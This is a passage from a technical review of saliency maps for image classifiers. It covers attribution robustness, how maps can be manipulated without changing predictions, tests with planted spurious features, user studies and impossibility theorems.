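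Etmann and colleagues warn that this resemblance is not the same as interpretability. A black pixel with value 0 adds nothing to x·z, even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke there. The resemblance also depends on how the pixels are encoded.

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five networks on ImageNet. The adversarially trained versions were 11 to 21 percentage points less accurate, but their gradient-based maps located objects significantly better. There was no significant difference for Grad-CAM or for methods that alter the input, such as LIME, so users of those methods would lose accuracy without this benefit.

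Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report another drawback of adversarial training. In their experiments, it made maps sparser and steadier under random noise but worsened relative output stability, which is the proportional change in the map divided by the change in the logits. As a partial remedy, they added a block that blurs the feature maps early in the network. The table shows the results for the plain gradient. Lower stability scores are better.

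| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette, output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

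The blur clearly helped on Fashion MNIST but hardly helped on CIFAR-10, and it didn't bring the score back to the ordinary network's level on any dataset.

The trade-off may partly come from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits steadier, so the denominator shrinks. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 0.6 and its logits by 0.3, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 0.4 and 0.1, the ratio rises to 4 even though the map has become steadier. This explanation is plausible because the maps did become steadier under noise in these experiments.

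Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate their trust in the maps from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.02 for the ordinary networks to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with the added blur. The students were judging how the maps looked, so their ratings don't test whether the maps are faithful to the networks.

### Training on the attributions themselves

Attribution regularisation adds a term to the training objective that penalises unstable maps directly. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) lists several such objectives, including

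loss(x) + λ max ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁

The maximum is over all images x̃ close to x, and IG(x, x̃) is the integrated gradients attribution from x to x̃, with the original image as the baseline. By completeness, these attributions sum to the change in output between the two images. If their absolute values are small, the output cannot change much, so the term makes both the prediction and the map more robust. Another objective penalises the angle between the integrated gradients maps of the two images.

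*Robust Attribution Regularization* tested this approach on images of digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers, using Ghorbani and colleagues' attack. The maps were consistently harder to change than those of ordinarily trained networks, and the predictions were about as robust as with methods that protect only predictions. Kiourti and colleagues criticise such evaluations because researchers design the training around the same kind of attack they then use as the test.

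Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on Imagenette, including the much simpler one of raising the learning rate. Large training steps tend to move a network out of narrow valleys of the loss and into flatter regions. Under some idealised assumptions, they proved that this also reduces curvature with respect to the input. Their sensitivity score is the largest distance an attack can create between two maps scaled to length 1, minus a penalty if the prediction changes.

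| Defence | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, sensitivity | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus from the start of training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

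If the prediction stays the same, a score of 0.61 means the attack turned the map by about 36 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees. The gradient penalty did about as well as the large learning rate but made training take roughly four times as long.

Softplus was far less harmful when the network trained with it from the start, because the weights could adapt. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because the undefended ResNet-50 reached only 77%, while Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3% on the same dataset with ordinary training. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, and the undefended one was probably not well tuned. Some of the benefit of a larger learning rate may therefore disappear with a stronger baseline network.

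The gains also often did not extend to maps of a transformer's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model relates image patches to one another. A softmax makes these weights sum to 1, and large learning rates concentrate them on fewer patches. When nearly all the attention is on one patch, a small change to the image can shift it to another. Replacing the softmax with a different form of attention restored the gains but made existing trained weights unusable.

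## Can models with identical predictions have different maps?

Two models that make the same predictions can produce different maps for the same image. This is possible because softmax discards some of the information in the logits, and because real data cover only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Perturbing an input very slightly, or shifting it and adjusting the model's bias to compensate, can also change a map without changing the prediction.

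### Adding the same amount to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(g(x)), and this factor cancels in the division. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g.

For example, suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two logits, 2x₁ and 0. The gradient of the first logit is (2, 0), so only x₁ seems to matter. Adding 10x₂ to both logits gives a second model, with logits 2x₁ + 10x₂ and 10x₂. The gradient of its first logit is (2, 10), so x₂ looks five times as important as x₁. Yet both models give the first class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁)), which doesn't depend on x₂.

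Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit means nothing on its own, because g can be any function. Tests that delete pixels can have the same flaw. Changing x₂ from 1 to 0 lowers the first logit of the altered model by 10, which would seem to confirm the misleading map. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

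Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, changed the Grad-CAM maps of VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, without changing its predictions. They added the same term to every logit, and that term depended only on the top left corner of the last feature maps. Grad-CAM then highlighted that corner whether the class being explained was "soccer ball", "maze" or a breed of dog. The paper shows only a few pictures, but the probabilities stay the same for any input because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output.

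Ordinary training does not remove such a term, because the training objective depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas think one could also arise by accident, but they did not measure how often this happens.

### Does explaining the probability solve this?

The gradient of a class's probability p_c combines the gradients of all the logits:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c Σₖ pₖ (∂S_c/∂x − ∂Sₖ/∂x)

Any function added to all logits cancels inside the brackets. In the example, both models give p(1 − p) · (2, 0), where p is the probability of the first class. The maps Lerma and Lucas made from probabilities were therefore the same before and after their change.

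Subtracting the other classes can also make a map more specific. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) applies Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" to a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The map also highlighted the dog when Grad-CAM used the logit, but not when it used the probability.

The drawback of using the probability is that its gradient saturates. When p_c is close to 1, every other pₖ is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. In the two-input model, the gradient of the probability is about (0.21, 0) at x₁ = 1 but less than 10⁻¹⁶ at x₁ = 20. Cai reports a photograph that ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The map from the logit highlighted the animal, but the map from the probability did not.

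*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023), by the same two researchers, suggests the logarithm of the probability as a third option. But for a single image, its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by p_c. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor, which explains why Lerma and Lucas saw hardly any change in Grad-CAM. Cai instead adds the logit to the log-probability. This brings back the axolotl but also g, so anyone who can change the logits can again change the map.

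Explaining the difference between two logits, S_c − S_k, avoids both problems. The function added to both logits cancels, and the gradient does not vanish merely because the model is confident. In the example, the gradient of this difference is (2, 0) for both models. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses this approach in a method related to Grad-CAM. The user has to choose the comparison class, so the map explains why the model prefers "dog" to "cat", which is narrower than explaining why it answered "dog".

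Some models don't have this freedom. A model that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis often has one logit, which it converts directly into a probability, so changing the logit changes the prediction. *How to Probe* (2025) similarly recommends training models with many classes by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so that the level of every logit matters.

Lerma and Lucas favour applying integrated gradients to the probability rather than the logit, because the path from the baseline usually includes points where the model is still uncertain. The choice also determines when implementation invariance applies, since two networks with the same probabilities but different logits are guaranteed the same map only if the method explains the probabilities.

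Two models are guaranteed to have the same loss gradients only if their probabilities agree exactly for all inputs. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid ripple to the training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class. A ripple of 0.001 · sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Two models can therefore make almost the same predictions everywhere and still have very different gradients.

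### Why logit gradients usually look sensible

If the gradient of a logit can be anything, it is odd that in ordinary networks it so often picks out the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that these gradients describe what images of a class look like. They treat the logit as the logarithm of a probability density:

p(x | c) ∝ exp(S_c(x))

On this reading, every classifier contains an implicit model of which images are typical of each class, and the gradient shows how to make an image more typical. The added 10x₂ makes images with a large x₂ more typical of both classes, but doesn't help tell the classes apart. They hypothesise that gradient maps look structured when this implicit model resembles the distribution of real images.

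To test this, they trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the first normally. For the next two, they added a training term that moved the implicit density towards the real data in one and away from it in the other. For the fourth, they only penalised large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's gradients from a random start, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

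| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Density moved away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Density moved towards the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The networks in the last two rows also had the clearest maps, and their maps were the best at finding pixels the network didn't need. These maps were better at finding such pixels for the ordinary network than its own gradients were. This fits the claim that gradient maps carry information about the data and not just about one network's decisions.

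The experiment does not show that the density caused the improvement, though. Much of it may come from smoother networks, because the gradient penalty gave the best generated images without any training on the density. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training would produce a realistic density. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

### What the data leave undetermined

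Two models can have different maps even if they differ only on inputs that never occur in the data, and explaining probabilities does not fix this. Suppose x₁ = x₂ in every example. The functions x₁ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ then agree on all of them, and both give 3 at (3, 3). But their gradients are (1, 0) and (6, −5), so one map gives x₂ a value of zero and the other gives it a large negative value. Both maps are correct because the functions differ where x₁ ≠ x₂. At (1, 0), for example, they give 1 and 6.

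Images have many such dependencies, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Researchers often assume that realistic images form a thin, curved surface, called the *data manifold*, within the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines how the output changes along this surface but does little to constrain how it changes in directions that leave it.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) generalises this into a theorem for the gradient, gradient times input and LRP with the ε-rule. For any model and any target map, there is another model with the same outputs on the whole surface and a map close to the target. If the surface has d dimensions and the full space has D, the mean squared error between that map and the target is at most d/D, with scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

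The estimated surface for Fashion MNIST has 30 dimensions and the images have 784 pixels, so the bound is about 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2 per pixel. The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training a network of a given design can find it.

They therefore also tested this in practice, producing networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 whose maps showed the number 42 for every image. The maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.8 to the target. They reported that accuracy changed by about 0.2%, which matches the results on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

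Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, also altered the maps of larger networks, using further training on three standard ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points, and the maps also changed for images they had not used in this training. Success varied greatly between networks. They could largely swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in VGG19, but hardly at all in DenseNet121.

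Heo and colleagues tested whether one of the altered networks had begun to use different parts of the image. They removed pixels in the order given by the original map, and the scores of the original and altered networks fell almost identically, which suggests that both still relied on the same regions. Pixels that ranked high in the altered map mattered less than randomly chosen ones. The altered maps came from Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation tests. Passing those tests shows that a map depends on the network's weights, and this dependence also allows someone to change the map by changing the weights.

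### Projecting the map onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the map that lies along the data. In the example with x₁ = x₂, the data lie along the direction (1, 1). Projecting a gradient onto this direction replaces both entries with their average, so (1, 0) and (6, −5) both become (0.5, 0.5). In general, two models that agree on the whole surface containing the data have the same projected gradient there, so changing that gradient requires changing predictions on realistic inputs.

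Finding the surface is difficult. For the digits and clothing, the team fitted a flat plane through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed on CIFAR-10, where the nearest neighbours were just different pictures, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. The training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet. With these estimates, the projected maps of the original and altered networks looked much alike, and deliberate attempts to alter the projected maps were considerably less successful.

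Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) found in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that even random maps, which have nothing to do with any model, look structured after projection. A projected map therefore still needs a randomisation test.

Bordt and colleagues also measured how much of an ordinary map's length remains after projection onto the data surface. They used artificial digits that lie on a known 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space. A random map retains about 10% of its length, while the gradient of an ordinary network retained 31% and that of an adversarially trained one retained 68%. High accuracy does not guarantee a high percentage, because they proved that a classifier can make no errors while its gradient points at right angles to the surface for almost half of the examples.

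Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, suggest that robust training helps because it lowers sensitivity in every direction, while a classifier has to stay sensitive along the data to tell the classes apart. In the example, every linear function ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ fits the data equally well. Penalising the squared length of the gradient, a² + (1 − a)², selects the function with the smallest value, at a = 0.5. Its gradient is (0.5, 0.5), the same answer as projection. In their experiments, too strong a penalty lowered accuracy and made the gradients look less like real images again.

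But (0.5, 0.5) does not show which input the model uses. The functions x₁, x₂ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ all have this projected gradient, yet they behave very differently when x₁ and x₂ differ. The projected map is hard to manipulate because it omits the information that distinguishes these functions. If x₂ is a spurious feature that always accompanies the real one in the data, the map therefore cannot show whether the model depends on it.

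### What an auditor can conclude

Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by

0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds taxes as a third feature. If everyone pays 40% of their income, then 0.4 · income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this amount without changing any decision. The gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), so gender now seems irrelevant.

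An auditor who has only past decisions and their maps cannot detect this from the decisions, because an unmanipulated model would have made the same ones. So a map that shows gender as unimportant is not evidence that the bank treats women fairly.

The auditor learns much more by choosing the inputs. Changing an applicant's gender while keeping income and taxes fixed raises the score by 1.8 in both models, which multiplies the odds of a loan by about six. This reveals the discrimination without any map. Entering taxes that do not match the income reveals the manipulation, because an extra 0.01 in taxes lowers the altered model's score by 10 and leaves the original's unchanged. An auditor who knows how the features are related can also add the map's scores for income and taxes. With gradient times input, these two scores almost cancel, and gender is again the largest contribution for most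 applicants.

For image models, it is harder to know which features depend on one another, but an auditor with access to the weights can at least compute the maps independently and compare several methods. In experiments by Heo and colleagues, alterations aimed at LRP also succeeded against Grad-CAM in 0% to 96.5% of images, depending on the network and the goal, so a second method would have shown a discrepancy in some cases but hardly ever in others. SmoothGrad was harder to alter, and doing so reduced top-five accuracy by around 10%. Adding random noise to the weights did not undo the alterations, and adversarial training did not prevent them.

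## Do saliency maps reveal what a model relies on?

A saliency map can depend on the model's weights and stay steady under noise, yet still highlight parts of an image that the model doesn't rely on. To test for this, researchers need a model for which they already know which features matter. Deletion tests are a poor substitute because their rankings depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, found the same problem with audio and brain recordings. Several teams have therefore planted spurious features in training data, confirmed that the models learned them, and checked whether the maps highlighted them. The results depend heavily on whether the user already suspects the feature.

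### A source tag in horse pictures

The strongest evidence for saliency maps comes from a spurious feature that nobody had planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that works from statistics of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both classifiers recognised horses with high accuracy. In the LRP maps, the network's scores lay on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's scores were concentrated in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

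Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits show, independently of LRP, that the classifier relied on the tag.

Looking through thousands of maps is slow, so the team also developed SpRAy, which groups images with similar maps for a person to inspect. For the Fisher vector classifier, it found four groups of horse pictures: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in an upright picture, and a tag in a wide one. SpRAy also showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected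 maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

So saliency maps can expose a spurious feature that nobody suspects. They also seem to have done this in the 2025 study of Alzheimer's brain scans by Tinauer and colleagues. But we can't calculate a success rate from such discoveries, because nobody knows how many spurious features the same maps missed.

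### Planting a feature the network must use

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could then tell skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy when the images contained no animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. The team compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background. Structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.08 for two variants of SmoothGrad.

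A more lenient comparison gave values between 0.78 and 0.98, and the team concluded that the methods do identify the background. However, this comparison weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, so a method scores higher for drawing the background in the same way with and without the animal. VarGrad, one of the two SmoothGrad variants, scored 0.075 against the ideal map and 0.98 against the weighted one.

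It is also unclear what the ideal map should mark. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone, so a map that marks the animal could be right.

Zhou and colleagues designed their own experiment so that only the planted feature could help a network predict the label. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, chosen as four pairs that networks easily confuse. For each pair, they relabelled the photographs positive or negative by coin toss, then altered only the positive ones by blurring them, changing their brightness or hue, adding noise or adding a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, and its chance of reaching 95% on the 200 test photographs is below 10⁻⁴³,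 so any network that reaches 95% must be using the alteration.

The team trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95%. For these networks, they measured how much of a map's total score, ignoring signs, fell inside the area where the alteration could appear. A correct map would score close to 100%. None of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for areas that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would score 40%.

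This measure is strict because low scores across the rest of the image add up. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of an image and each of its pixels scores ten times as high as each pixel elsewhere. A viewer would notice the watermark on the map at once, but it would receive only about a third of the total score.

Other results from the same experiments are harder to excuse. The maps often marked a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing, although a network can answer "negative" because it finds no watermark. SHAP gave more of its score to larger watermarks, so it worked best on those a person would be most likely to notice without it. The networks relied more on the alteration as training progressed, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks clearly rose to match. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to first train a network that has to use a known feature and check that the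 chosen method marks it.

### When the model combines several features

A spurious feature may matter only in combination with another feature. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, studied this with 64-by-64-pixel images containing up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They trained networks to follow seven rules and checked that the networks did so on new images covering every combination of objects. Two rules each used a single object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present", and the other five combined objects. In one of those five, the small box decided the answer if the large box was present, and the letter decided it otherwise.

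A method succeeded on a type of image if more than half of the map's total score fell on the objects that the rule used. With the two single-object rules, most methods met this threshold on average, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every type of image for both rules. Scores fell as the images became more crowded, even though the rule stayed the same.

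Every method did worse with the combined rules. Only one version of LRP succeeded on every type of image for any of these rules, and it did so only for the rule "answer 1 if both boxes are present". Integrated gradients highlighted almost every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

Some of these failures reflect the limits of what any saliency map can show. When an image contains only the large box, a network that follows the rule about the small box answers 0 because the small box is missing, and no pixel represents a missing box. On the other hand, the black background probably improved the results of methods that multiply by the input, because they give zero-valued pixels no score. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far below one half in its worst cases, even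 with the single-object rules.

### Features the user suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared users who know what to look for with users who don't. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and in each dataset they tied one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on the feature, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the tied class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every feature.

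A user who suspects that a network relies on the tag can look at the saliency map of an image that contains it. The table shows the structural similarity (SSIM) between such maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag, for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Knees, relies on tag | Knees, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
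|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence that the network uses the tag, because the normal networks' maps resemble the ideal map almost as closely as those of networks that do use it, and in one case more closely. Guided backpropagation has the highest values in every column, as expected, since it copies visible edges whether or not the last layers use them. Adebayo and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the methods can detect a visible feature that the user already suspects.

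The measurements may somewhat overstate the false alarms, for two reasons. First, the ideal map is dark almost everywhere, which inflates SSIM. Second, a network counted as normal if the tag rarely changed its answer, but the tag could still have slightly raised or lowered the logit, and a faithful map would then give the tag some importance.

None of the four methods revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. Blur has no outline of its own, and a viewer who sees saliency scores scattered over a background has little reason to connect them with how sharp it is.

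### Features nobody suspects

A user who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. The 2022 study simulated this by comparing maps from the spurious and normal networks on untagged images. If the two maps are alike, the user gets no warning. Mean SSIM was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation, but 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. On Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps from these last three methods did differ.

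The difference is hard to interpret because the maps of two normal networks trained from different starting weights may differ just as much. A user also has no normal network to compare theirs with.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, accounted for differences in starting weights by training many networks. For each planted feature (a small square, a stripe or noise), they trained 200 networks on pictures of simple shapes, 100 that relied on the feature and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single heatmap whether the network relied on the feature, and tested it on networks it had not seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

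| Images shown | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Tied class, without the feature | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| Other classes, without the feature | 59% | 69% | 61% |

So the maps do contain information about the spurious feature, even for images that lack it. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often cannot see this information and that researchers need new techniques to extract it. But their experiment does not provide a technique for finding a feature that nobody suspects, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of networks with the same planted feature, so someone had to know about the feature first.

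The horse tag and the aeroplane padding were easier cases in one respect, because both were present in the images whose maps Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected. A team looking for an unknown shortcut should therefore inspect maps for as much of the training data as possible, since the shortcut must occur there, and not just for a few typical images.

### Do people reject the faulty model?

Even a correct map is useful only if it changes someone's decision. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated whether they would recommend each model for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

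For a sound model, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that this model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. The researchers caution that people may rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

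The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned only some of them about possible spurious features. One group saw predictions without any explanation. The alternatives to saliency maps included TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, and a list of the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives median ratings on the same scale.

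| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who received no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two the same. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful. But their median rating of the spurious model was 3, which indicates indecision rather than rejection, and adding a warning did not lower it. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model.

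### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions, no method in a large family that includes integrated gradients and SHAP can avoid these failures. The questions are about what happens near the given input, such as whether the output would rise if a feature rose a little, or whether the output responds to that feature at all.

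The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is measured here against the model's average output across baselines if there are several. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

The result also depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models cannot.

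With a single feature, the proof is short. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. There is only one score, so completeness fixes it as f(1) − f(0). Now compare two models:

- Model A is f(x) = x everywhere.
- Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, and then falls as f(x) = 2 − x.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives both a score of 1. But a small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. Models that behave the same way near the input can also get different scores. A third model could match A near x = 1 but output −4 at the baseline, which would give it a score of 5.

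With many features, one can choose models that depend only on the feature in question. Linearity then gives that feature the same score as in the one-feature case.

Now suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the score whether the output is rising. The rule receives the same score for A and B, so it answers "rising" with the same probability q for both. It is right about A with probability q and right about B with probability 1 − q. The two always add up to 1, exactly as they would for someone who ignored the score and guessed. In the terms of statistical testing, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

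specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of a correct answer for the two kinds of behaviour that the user wants to tell apart.

The score of 1 correctly measures the feature's contribution, but the user asked about sensitivity. The plain gradient, which is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, measures sensitivity correctly within a small enough neighbourhood. It can mislead about larger changes.

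The theorem is about the worst case, so integrated gradients and SHAP could still do well on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three sets of small images, with ten networks for each. They checked whether each method could be used to tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

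The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems. The experiments treated each pixel as a feature and changed it on its own by up to 10% of its range, but few people use a heatmap to predict the effect of such a change. People usually want to know whether a region matters, and a method that fails on single pixels could still identify the right region.

### Correlated features

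A more recent theorem concerns models that people retrain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved with computer-checked proofs that no ranking of correlated features can have all of three properties:

- *faithful*: it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance
- *stable*: it is the same for every model that training could produce
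- *complete*: it decides every pair of features, without ties (this has nothing to do with attributions summing to the change in output)

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to place one of these features above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it places them in the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

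The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the assumption. Caraker and colleagues show that the assumption holds if the features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training algorithm has no built-in bias towards any of them. Correlation alone isn't enough, because if one feature is a noisy copy of another, training may favour the clean one every time, and all the models would then rank the two in the same order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, the team found unstable rankings in 68%.

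Their remedy is to average the attributions over many models trained from different random seeds. They report that with 25 or more models, fewer than 1% of the comparisons between features flip. Interchangeable features end up tied, so the ranking no longer orders every pair of features.

The theorem is about a feature's importance in a whole model, but the same argument works for neighbouring pixels in a single image. This argument is a reason not to treat one network's map as a fact about the data. It is less of an obstacle for someone checking a particular network, who only needs a map that is faithful to that network. An average over 25 networks could even hide that the one in use relies on the hospital tag.

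### Asking the model directly

When a user already suspects a feature, the most reliable test in all these studies was to change that feature and look at the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the horse tag, and Adebayo and colleagues did it in their 2022 study to decide which networks relied on a spurious feature. The test needs no attribution method, only two predictions per image, one with the feature and one without.

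Bilodeau and colleagues give such tests a guarantee. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. The user tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ and reports that the model is sensitive to it if the output ever changes by more than ε. If the model ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the model is sensitive to the feature, the probability of detecting this is at least

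1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1, the feature changes by up to δ = 0.05 and the output changes by ε = 0.01, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five queries detect the sensitivity with a probability of about 92%.

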